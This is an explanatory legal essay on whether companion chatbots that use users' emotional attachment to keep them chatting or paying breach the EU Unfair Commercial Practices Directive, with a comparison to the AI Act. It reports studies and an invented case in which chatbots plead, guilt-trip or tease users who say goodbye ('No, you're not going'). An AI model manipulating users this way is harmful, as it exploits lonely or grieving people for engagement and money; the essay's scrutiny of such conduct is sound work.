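# Companion chatbots as undue influence under the EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

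## What do companion chatbots do to keep their users, and what does the directive prohibit?

A companion chatbot is an AI product that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested how these apps reply when a customer says they are going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The reply from one app, Nomi, included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

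The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, is the general law on how businesses may treat consumers before, during and after a sale. It bans aggressive commercial practices, including "undue influence", which roughly means using power over a consumer to pressure their decision. The legal question is whether a company breaks that ban when its chatbot uses a person's attachment to keep them talking or paying. The directive is in force, and the European Commission is reviewing it as part of its current review of EU consumer law on digital fairness.

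### Why attachment is worth money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, one-off in-app purchases and advertising, and they also collect valuable personal data. Most combine several of these. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that five of six popular apps sold premium add-ons and three (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) carried advertisements. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested had an in-app currency, virtual money that users spend on extras such as items for their character or better AI-generated content. One of them, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Rauh and colleagues' group at Trinity College Dublin, found that all five apps' policies mention using customers' data to train AI and at least tacitly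 acknowledge using it for advertising.

All these income streams grow the longer a customer stays. According to De Freitas and colleagues, many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many of their customers in the long run, so companies have an obvious reason to try to keep users when they are about to leave. On advertising, Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that emotionally dependent users find it hard to switch to a competitor, spend more time in the app, and disclose intimate things that make the advertising more valuable. He was writing after OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertisements on ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many people also use for emotional support. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what companies do, but it fits how some of the apps work.

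Several companion chatbots make users earn or pay for closeness with their character. In Paradot the user collects "relationship points" to reach higher levels, and in Linky, Paradot and Replika higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of the subscription screen. Paradot notified one of Rauh and colleagues' annotators that the character was forming memories of their conversations, but when the annotator clicked to read them, an offer to upgrade appeared instead. Users can become attached enough to give a company leverage over them. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, some users reacted with something like grief.

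### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases. At least one phrase appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. A goodbye is therefore a sign, detectable by software, that a user is about to leave.

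To see what the apps do with that signal, the researchers audited 200 farewells from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. In each conversation with the real app, an OpenAI model playing the user wrote four messages of small talk, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list. Two coders read each reply. Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one form of emotional manipulation, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Flourish had none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. Since each conversation started fresh and lasted only four exchanges, the manipulative replies can't have depended on a long relationship with the user. Flourish's result also shows that a company can run a companion app without manipulative farewells.

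The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of them on people, leaving out the rarest, in which the chatbot ignores the user's goodbye and keeps talking. In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, with wording from the audit. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional company's chatbot and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

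| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye (mean) | Seconds spent after goodbye (mean) | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
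| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages users sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, which rose from a very small base of 0.23 to 3.60. These users stayed about 80 seconds longer, and a chatbot that promises "one more thing" more or less invites the user to ask what it is.

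The reasons people stayed matter more for the law than the size of the increase. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger explained part of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, because people wrote back to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in 75.4% of these conversations and answered politely in 42.8%, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left.

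Guilt had no measurable effect, which makes this study hard to use as evidence about attachment. The researchers had expected that result, since a single conversation with a stranger gives people little to feel guilty about. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so the tactic works even on people who have no bond with the chatbot. Pleas like Nomi's seem likely to work better on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year, but these experiments didn't test that.

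The tactics carry different risks for the company. Participants rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The needy and coercive replies also made them much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out reply, the most effective of the five, had none of these effects. In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this tactic as manipulation, although his participants did rate it as more manipulative when asked. De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary of the research, adds that curiosity becomes less effective once people perceive an intent to manipulate. Since customers may not leave over the most effective tactic, market pressure alone is unlikely to remove it.

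### Manipulation outside the conversation

The farewell study covers one moment in a chat, while Rauh and colleagues examined the whole product. The AI Accountability Lab's brief of July 2026 is based on their counts. The researchers picked five apps from a list of over 130: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These had the most users among the apps that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their character. A researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, first signing up, then using the free features, then buying a subscription and cancelling it. Two people independently annotated each app's recordings from the second and third rounds.

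The annotators recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as unclear prices or false claims about what a subscription buys. Another 100 concerned how an app presents choices, typically by placing a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". The remaining 89 went into an open category for anything else. Annotators also used this category when they were unsure, and they disagreed there about twice as often as on average. Many of the 276 are pushy designs common in mobile apps, so the total is not a count of legal violations.

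The 171 instances of anthropomorphism, meaning design that presents the software as a person, are more specific to companion chatbots. Over a third implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or desires. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character did and thought while the user was away. Characters professed a connection with the user very soon after the first messages, and most apps responded to news of a cancellation by expressing sadness or asking for reasons. At least 67 instances were in the interface, which the company designs, and 84 were in text or images that a model generated.

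That split bears on where the manipulative farewells come from, a question De Freitas and colleagues leave open. They could come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from behavior the models learned without anyone noticing. The AI Accountability Lab treats the choice of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence of intent, which is plausible for a subscription screen but much less so for a single sentence from a language model.

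Neither study measured whether these practices make people spend more money or cause long-term harm. The experiments recorded how many minutes US adults stayed, how many messages they sent, and whether they intended to quit, but not whether they actually cancelled. Rauh and colleagues documented the design as a new user met it in November 2025 and did not test how users respond. Neither study included minors or followed customers with an established attachment over time. The two studies do show that pleas and hooks are common in popular apps when users try to leave, that they delay people who have said they want to go, and that they appear in products full of prompts to pay.

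### How the directive is built

The UCPD binds "traders", which covers any person or company acting for business purposes and anyone acting on their behalf. It protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Member states write its rules into national law, and their courts and authorities enforce them. None of the five companies in the Dublin review is based in the EU, and the terms or policies of four of the apps specify the law of California, Maryland or Singapore as the governing law. Rauh and colleagues consider such clauses incompatible with EU consumer rights when people get the app through an app store in the EU.

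The directive applies to commercial practices, defined broadly as "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The 2005 definition of a product mentioned only goods and services, but the consolidated text of September 2026 expressly includes digital services and digital content, so a chatbot subscription clearly counts. The directive protects consumers' economic interests and does not affect contract law or health and safety rules. If it conflicts with another EU law that regulates a specific aspect of unfair practices, the other law takes precedence.

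The directive's most specific prohibitions are in Annex I, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it, is giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize. Nobody has to prove that a listed practice affects consumers, and legislators can change the list only by revising the directive. Member states have to assess the unfairness of all other practices case by case, according to guidance from the European Commission's staff.

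Under Articles 6 and 7, a trader misleads by giving false information, or by presenting correct information deceptively, about matters such as the product's nature, main characteristics or price, or the trader's motives. A trader can also mislead by omitting or obscuring information that consumers need, including the commercial intent of a practice when the context doesn't make it apparent. In each case, the practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

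Articles 8 and 9 deal with aggressive practices. The trader must use harassment, coercion or undue influence. This must significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct regarding the product, or be likely to, and it must thereby cause, or be likely to cause, a decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Article 9 lists what a court has to take into account:

- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
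- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- the trader's knowing exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- onerous or disproportionate barriers to exercising contractual rights, such as the right to cancel
- threats of action that would be illegal

Article 5, the directive's general clause, can also cover practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. It prohibits a practice that falls short of "professional diligence", the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader in that field, and that also materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. Under Article 11, courts or authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence, so an authority would not need to establish whether anyone at the company intended the chatbot to beg users to stay.

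The directive defines only one of the three aggressive means, undue influence. Undue influence means "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". The power, the pressure and the effect on the decision are separate requirements.

A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or give it up, or to exercise a contractual right. Deciding not to act counts too, so a customer who considers cancelling but stays has made a transactional decision.

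The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. National courts use their own judgement to determine how such a person would typically react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. They don't need a survey or an experiment, because the average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical one. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, such as children, the standard is the average member of that group.

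Article 5(3) covers vulnerable consumers. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Courts then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The preamble puts "such as" before the same characteristics, which leaves some room to argue that the list is not exhaustive.

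## When does using a person's attachment count as undue influence?

In an invented case, Ana began talking to a companion character called Leo after her father died, and she has chatted with it most evenings for eight months. One night she types that she is going to bed. The app replies as Leo, "Please don't leave me alone tonight." A blurred second message follows, with a button to unlock it for €15 a month, and Ana subscribes.

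Whether this was an aggressive practice depends on the company's power over Ana, the pressure it applied, how much that limited her ability to make an informed decision, and the likely effect on a transactional decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted these rules in cases about phone contracts, SIM cards, a supermarket promotion and bank loans, so applying those cases to Leo means arguing by analogy.

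### Does the company have power over Ana?

The company decides how Leo behaves and whether Leo continues to exist. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that companies can steer, change or end these relationships at will, and that some users felt disoriented and distressed when companies did so. Ana can't take Leo to a competitor, and the company has eight months of what she has confided. This gives the company power over her that a shop selling her a sofa doesn't have.

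Ana's attachment to Leo gives the company leverage over her, because it has complete control over Leo and a rival can only offer her a different companion. She can still close the app whenever she likes or download a rival, so one could object that control over a product isn't power over the customer. That objection seems right for someone on their first evening with an app, but it is weaker for someone as attached as Ana.

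Some scholars would find power much earlier. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax, Hans-W. Micklitz and colleagues argued in 2022 that online traders design the setting where people choose and hold the data on how they behave. On this view, called digital asymmetry, all online consumers are vulnerable, not just special groups. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, report the related criticism that digital interfaces can detect, amplify or even create vulnerabilities. Ana's case doesn't need this wider theory. If courts accepted all of it, the company would have had power over Ana from her first login, but nearly every online trader would have the same power over its customers, and the requirement would no longer distinguish companion apps from ordinary online shops.

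### Selling comfort and exploiting attachment

Ana downloaded the app because she wanted someone warm to talk to, and the company sells Leo's warmth. Teo and colleagues argue that a companion has to seem somewhat human to work, that many users report it eases their loneliness, and that a subscription business of this kind is not straightforwardly harmful. They add that people read human qualities into software that uses human language, whether or not its designers want them to. If attachment alone counted as exploitation, the directive would prohibit the product itself, and nothing in Articles 8 and 9 suggests that it does.

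But a user can want a warm companion without wanting the company to use that warmth when they try to leave. A company can offer warmth without using it this way, as Flourish does. If there is any exploitation, it lies in using the attachment when someone is deciding whether to leave or pay. Users who set their character to be clingy or jealous are a harder case. They asked for needy goodbyes, so their complaint about getting one is weak, at least when the goodbye isn't followed by a payment button.

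### Is a plea pressure?

The closest authority is Orange Polska (C-628/17), from 2019. The phone company sent couriers to customers with a contract, and the customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The Court held that this is not aggressive in itself. Undue influence requires the trader to apply a certain degree of pressure, which *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, describes as "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will". The trader must do something further that makes the consumer uncomfortable or confuses their thinking about the decision.

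In the Court's examples, a courier warns that signing later will mean worse terms, or that the customer risks contractual penalties or a suspended service. In another, he says his employer may give him a bad evaluation if the customer refuses or delays. This last example is the best available support for treating Leo's plea as pressure, because the courier's only leverage is the customer's sympathy.

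Point 30 of Annex I, the directive's blacklist, prohibits a trader outright from making a similar plea, that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. Leo has no job, so point 30 doesn't apply, and courts can't extend an exhaustive list by analogy. They can still treat a plea outside the list as pressure after looking at the circumstances, as in the courier example. Ana's circumstances are arguably worse. She has confided in Leo for eight months, while the courier is a stranger to the consumer. The courier may also really get a bad evaluation, but nobody has shown that Leo suffers when Ana goes to bed.

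A single "I'll miss you" surely doesn't force anyone's will, and people who run bars and gyms say it to their regulars too. Companies will reply that such persuasion is not pressure. The plea to Ana goes further because it contradicts a wish she has just stated and comes with a demand for money. The difference is one of degree, and under Orange Polska, national courts decide when persuasion becomes pressure.

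Legal scholars disagree about whether influence that people don't notice can be undue influence. Philipp Hacker argues that "one cannot be pressured without noticing it", which would put most covert manipulation outside the definition. Esposito and Ferreira (2024) quote him and disagree in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*. They study what they call hyper-engaging dark patterns, which are interfaces that use data analysis and known features of human behaviour to make people spend more time on a service.

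Esposito and Ferreira explain the mechanism with the Hook Model, a marketing recipe. A trigger such as a notification prompts the user to act, and the action brings an unpredictable reward. The user then puts something of value into the service, which makes them more likely to return. Anticipating a reward motivates people more than receiving it, so the cycle repeats. Esposito and Ferreira write about social media feeds, but companion apps can work the same way. Leo's blurred message offers an unpredictable reward, and eight months of shared history are a large investment.

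Esposito and Ferreira give several reasons for reading "pressure" broadly enough to cover such designs:

- Some social scientists use the word for any manipulation.
- A consumer can notice the pressure of a "limited offer" without noticing that it exploits a bias.
- The definition expressly covers pressure without physical force.
- The Court often prefers the interpretation that protects consumers more.

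These are reasonable arguments, but the article came out in March 2024, before the Court's judgment in Compass Banca (C-646/22) that November. An Italian bank had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and customers signed both contracts at once. The Italian competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million because it considered the practice aggressive: the presentation, or "framing", led people to believe that the insurance was compulsory. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), another post on the same blog, reports that the Court held that framing "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure", even if it is likely to create a bias. A design that merely exploits a bias is therefore hard to call undue influence.

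Wind Tre (C-54/17), decided in 2018, gives the broad view only limited support. According to Mondaq (2018), Vodafone and Wind sold SIM cards with paid internet and voicemail services already switched on, without first telling customers or getting their permission. The Court held that this could be inertia selling, which means demanding payment for something the customer never ordered. Customers who don't know about a charge can't feel pressed to accept it, so a practice can evidently be aggressive without the customer noticing it. But inertia selling is on the blacklist, so it counts as aggressive without proof of pressure.

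Undue influence best fits the less effective tactics of companion chatbots. A needy plea is easy to notice and satisfies even Hacker's definition. The hint that the character has "one more thing" to say relies on curiosity and looks more like framing, but it kept people in the chat longest in the farewell experiments.

### Grief, loneliness and the other Article 9 factors

Esposito and Ferreira regard Article 9's list of factors as open-ended because, in Orange Polska, the Court relied on the consumer's discomfort, which is not on the list, and did not go through every listed factor.

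Timing and persistence are easy to apply to Ana. The plea arrives late at night, in a private conversation, just after she has said she is leaving. The case for undue influence would be stronger if the app repeated the plea after a second goodbye. Threatening or abusive language is less common, though "No, you're not going" comes close. The factor on barriers to contractual rights matters when an app uses pleas to hinder a user who is trying to cancel. A threat of illegal action would have to be more extreme, such as a warning that the company will publish her chats.

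Article 9(c), on exploiting a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", bears most directly on attachment. The death of Ana's father is a specific misfortune, and a court could readily accept that grief impaired her judgment in the first weeks. Eight months later, the court would want to know her state of mind that evening. The clearest case is a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, because its customers come to it bereaved and the company can't claim it didn't know. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a hypothetical griefbot that nudges its user to buy products that evoke the deceased.

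Loneliness fits less well, because such a common condition is hard to describe as specific and many lonely people can judge a €15 subscription well. Still, "circumstance" is wide enough to include loneliness, which the US Surgeon General called a public health crisis in a 2023 advisory that Figueroa cites. Someone who has told the app that they have nobody else in the world has a better argument.

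A bolder argument is that Ana's attachment to Leo is itself the circumstance under Article 9(c). The wording doesn't require the misfortune to come from outside the product, and Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities" that develop through the conversations. Courts would probably be cautious, because Article 9(c) could then cover any customer who has grown very fond of a product.

The company must also be aware of the circumstance. Article 9(c) says "of which the trader is aware", which refers to the trader's state of mind, although Esposito and Ferreira maintain that nothing in the directive's wording does. Their wider point that undue influence does not require intent still holds, because awareness is not intent and Article 9(c) is only one factor among several. The ruling in Orange Polska depends on the effect of the trader's conduct, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on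 the directive, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin (2022), does not require a dark pattern to be intentional.

This matters because a language model may have produced Leo's plea without anyone at the company writing it or wanting it. Teo and colleagues see this lack of intent as a serious obstacle under rules on manipulation that presuppose a plan, but it is a much smaller obstacle here. The company should probably count as knowing about a death that Ana mentioned only to its software if the app stores the fact as a memory and uses it in later replies, because the company built it to do so.

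### Could Ana still make an informed decision?

Ana knew the price and knew that Leo was software. But the definition of undue influence concerns her *ability* to make an informed decision, and facts do little for that ability when the influence is emotional. Teo and colleagues note that users experience the connection as real even though they know it is artificial, and they criticise disclosure rules for assuming a purely rational user. Esposito and Ferreira similarly hold that telling people about habit-forming design doesn't free them from it. Ana also didn't know what the blurred message contained.

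However, the limit has to be significant. A plea that only delays someone for a minute hardly qualifies. A plea is much more likely to qualify if it leads a grieving person to buy a monthly subscription at midnight to stop a character from being sad.

The law measures a practice's effect on the average consumer, and Compass Banca is the leading case on who that is. The Court accepted that a reasonably observant person can have cognitive biases and that national courts may take them into account. It added that a court must establish that, in the particular situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed and circumspect person, and that the risk of a bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold.

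The Court's Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the judges, put more weight on the consumer's situation. Emiliou (2024) argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* that the average consumer may be unable to act rationally when buying a product that people tend to buy "compulsively or while under emotional stress". A companion app used at bedtime fits that description well. The Court itself mentioned that loan applicants are normally in need, though it was discussing whether the bank's practice was misleading.

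Ana might have a stronger case under the rule for vulnerable consumers, although its categories of infirmity, age and credulity don't obviously include grief or attachment. The 2021 guidance is broader and, in Wiggin's summary, treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational". The trader must still have been able to foresee the effect on a clearly identifiable group, and Teo and colleagues doubt that laws of this kind can deal with vulnerabilities that develop over time. But a company can easily identify from its records the people who have used its app every night for months.

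Esposito and Ferreira see no need for a special category of consumer because they think habit-forming design works on everyone, but the evidence they cite is less clear. In one review of research on adolescents and social media, around 10–15% experienced negative effects on their wellbeing, a similar share experienced positive ones, and most noticed little or no effect. These figures measure wellbeing rather than decision-making, but if companion apps affect people as unevenly, the average consumer is the wrong benchmark for the people the apps harm most.

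### What if Ana pays nothing?

Buying a subscription is plainly a transactional decision. In Trento Sviluppo (C-281/12, 2013), the Court extended the term to decisions directly related to a purchase, such as a shopper's decision to enter an Italian supermarket for a discounted laptop that turned out to be unavailable. The Court also required a link between the practice and the decision, so false information is not enough unless it is likely to lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If Ana had been planning to subscribe that night anyway, Leo's plea would not have changed her decision, although the directive requires only a likely effect on the average consumer.

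Now suppose the app sends the plea without the blurred message, and Ana stays for another 20 minutes free of charge. The company's power and the pressure are unchanged, so the case depends on whether continuing to chat is a transactional decision.

The Commission's 2021 guidance supports Ana's case, since it counts decisions to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as transactional decisions. Esposito and Ferreira also include how often and how long people use a platform. The argument is easiest to accept when the extra minutes earn money, for instance through advertisements. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the directive's definition of a transactional decision doesn't mention using a product. Entering a shop is a step towards buying something there, while 20 minutes of free conversation may lead to no purchase. The proposed Digital Fairness Act has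 new wording on continued use. Under the current directive, Ana would have a much stronger case if she already had a subscription and her goodbye was an attempt to cancel it, since staying subscribed is a transactional decision.

### What if Leo doesn't plead?

In another version of the evening, the app answers "Good night, sleep well" but still shows the blurred message and the payment button. The company has the same power over Ana, and she makes the same purchase, but the app no longer pressures her. After Compass Banca, charging her to read a message she is curious about is unlikely to amount to undue influence.

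Something similar has happened on Replika, which Claire Boine tested for *Emotional Attachment to AI Companions and European Law* (2023). Figueroa retells the episode. Within three minutes of downloading the app, and after 16 messages, Boine received "I miss you… Can I send you a selfie of me ..." The app then showed her a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly, although she had set it to friendship mode. Boine thinks the tactic was probably meant to get users to pay by unexpectedly arousing them. A user is unlikely to form much of an attachment in 16 messages, so undue influence would be hard to establish here too.

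The general clause in Article 5 is the fallback for both situations, because it requires neither power nor pressure. It applies when a practice breaches professional diligence, a standard based on honest market practice and good faith, and is likely to materially distort behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it "appreciably" impairs the ability to make an informed decision. This sounds like a slightly lower bar than "significantly", though it is unclear how much difference the word makes.

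Esposito and Ferreira argue that manipulative, habit-forming design breaches good faith because people expect a service to respect their autonomy. Pointing out that its competitors all do the same would be a poor defence for a company, because the standard refers to *honest* market practice and a common practice can be dishonest. The greater weakness of the general clause is its vagueness, which leaves companies with very little guidance in advance on which paywalls are acceptable. Locking a message that the app has just generated to arouse curiosity seems harder to justify than charging for voice calls.

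The rules on misleading practices could also apply, especially if the blurred message contains nothing of interest. Figueroa applies them to advertising in which the companion character itself recommends products during a conversation. He writes that companion apps had not yet fully adopted this format, but that general-purpose chatbots had begun to experiment with advertising. In his example, a user tells a companion about their low self-esteem, and it recommends a beauty product in the same caring tone. Even if everything it says about the product is true, the company may breach Article 7 by hiding the commercial intent, provided that this is likely to affect what the user buys. Figueroa prefers this approach to the AI Act's ban on manipulation. He would also go beyond disclosure and keep commercial messages out of such conversations. Article 7 alone doesn't require this, because a clearly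 labelled advertisement could comply with it and still draw on everything the user has confided.

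## What did the 2024 Fitness Check find, and does the AI Act fill the gap?

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commission began a review, called a Fitness Check, of whether the UCPD and the directives on consumer rights and unfair contract terms still protected people online. It drew on an external study, a behavioural study and several consultations, according to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* web page, and published the results on 3 October 2024. The public consultation had closed in February 2023, according to the timeline on *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*, a website that tracks the reform, so people answered it before much of the recent growth in companion apps.

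The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024) found that the directives' aims remain valid and their technology-neutral rules remain necessary, but that the law "cannot be considered sufficiently effective in tackling current and emerging consumer harms". Companies can't easily apply broad principles to interface design, and authorities can't be sure of winning if they bring a case. Several Member States had also adopted or considered their own laws on topics such as digital subscriptions, which could lead to different rules in different countries.

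The Commission conservatively estimates that problems consumers experience online cause €7.9 billion in harm a year, with the highest levels among younger people. Complying with the three directives costs businesses roughly €511 million to €737 million a year. Both figures cover far more than chatbots, so neither shows how much companion apps cost consumers or businesses. The Commission also cautioned that its evidence was limited and that it had struggled to separate the directives' effects from other influences.

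### Chatbots and addictive design in the Fitness Check

The Fitness Check's findings on AI chatbots mostly concern customer service. The law firm Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 8* (2025) lists them among the "other problems", along with dropshipping and ticket-buying bots. Of the consumers surveyed, 44% had struggled to resolve an issue because a company offered only an automated chatbot, 64% were concerned about businesses using AI chatbots, and 65% supported a right to ask for a human. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* identifies the lack of such a general right as the gap the review exposed. Ana has nearly the opposite problem, since she talks to software by choice and finds it hard to stop.

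The findings on addictive design are closer to her situation. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, draws on the full Fitness Check to list common techniques, including excessive notifications, gamification, rewards for continued use and penalties for inactivity. Paradot's relationship points fit that list well. BEUC also cites the Fitness Check on the mental and physical harm addictive design can cause. Wiggin (2024) reports the Commission's finding that no legislation specifically regulates addictive design.

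The Commission also considers personalisation that targets vulnerabilities a prevalent problem. An app that remembers a bereavement and uses it to time an offer would fit that description. According to BEUC, the Commission acknowledged a growing mismatch between the "average consumer" and how people behave online. This acknowledgement helps the case for reform more than it helps Ana, because a staff working document doesn't change the test a court has to apply.

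The Commission expected the AI Act and other recent digital laws to help consumers, but noted that they were not meant to address every problematic commercial practice. These laws apply to particular types of trader, business model or technology. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, find that the EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions, though the AI Act may cover some of what they do.

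### How the AI Act's ban on manipulation works

The AI Act is an EU regulation adopted in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and Article 5(1)(b) with the exploitation of vulnerable people. Under the 2024 text, a breach of Article 5(1)(a) has four parts:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
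2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The two middle steps closely follow the UCPD's general clause, including its word "appreciably", but they cover any decision, not just decisions about products. The difficulties are in the first and last steps.

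"Purposefully" seems to require a plan, which is hard to show for a sentence that a language model generated. It would be easier to show under one reading of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris gives in BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The clinic takes "purposeful" to refer to the product's intended use, not the developer's intention, and says a company needs safeguards to stop its system drifting into other uses. Courts may disagree, because the guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

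The bigger obstacle is showing significant harm, because Ana has lost only €15 a month and perhaps some sleep. The clinic's report for BEUC warns that this requirement often excludes psychological harm, but Recital 29 of the Act's preamble lists psychological health and financial interests alongside physical health. Its passage on exploiting vulnerabilities also includes harm that accumulates over time. Serious depression or a dangerous dependence could therefore qualify. An authority would still have to show how serious the harm was, or was likely to be, and connect it to the manipulation.

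Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique. This list of vulnerabilities is closed, and the clinic concludes that loneliness falls outside it, although companion apps appeal especially to lonely people.

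In its own position paper, BEUC is more optimistic about the same phrase, taking "specific social or economic situation" as a sign that EU law now recognises temporary vulnerability. Having nobody to talk to is arguably a social situation. But the examples in recital 29 are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, so it is hard to include a bereaved woman with a job and a phone. She would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone and has no list of vulnerabilities.

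The clinic goes further and claims that AI companions violate Article 5(1)(a) "by virtue of their design and functionalities". This is too strong as a general claim, because it would mean that the Article prohibits memory, warmth and a human-like voice even in apps that don't manipulate anyone or cause significant harm. The clinic itself describes the concepts of manipulation and significant harm as unclear.

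### What each law catches

Recital 29 describes the AI Act's ban as complementary to the UCPD. It adds that unfair commercial practices causing economic or financial harm are prohibited in all circumstances, whether or not they involve AI. A company can't defend itself under the directive by showing that its chatbot complies with the AI Act.

| | UCPD (undue influence) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) |
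|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Traders dealing with consumers | Those who supply an AI system or use one professionally |
| What an authority must prove | Power, pressure, a significant limit on informed choice, and a likely effect on a transactional decision | A manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |
| Which vulnerabilities count | Infirmity, age and credulity; also a grave misfortune or circumstance the trader knows about | Under (b), age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; (a) requires none |
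| Who enforces it | National consumer authorities and courts | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum fine | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned when authorities act jointly | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the difference in maximum fines is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. The AI Act figures come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and the 4% comes from Article 13 of the directive, which requires Member States to set their maximum at that level or higher for coordinated cross-border actions. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for these companies at the lower of its two amounts, rather than the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million, all of it in the countries concerned, would face at most €700,000 under the AI Act, against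 a UCPD maximum of at least €400,000.

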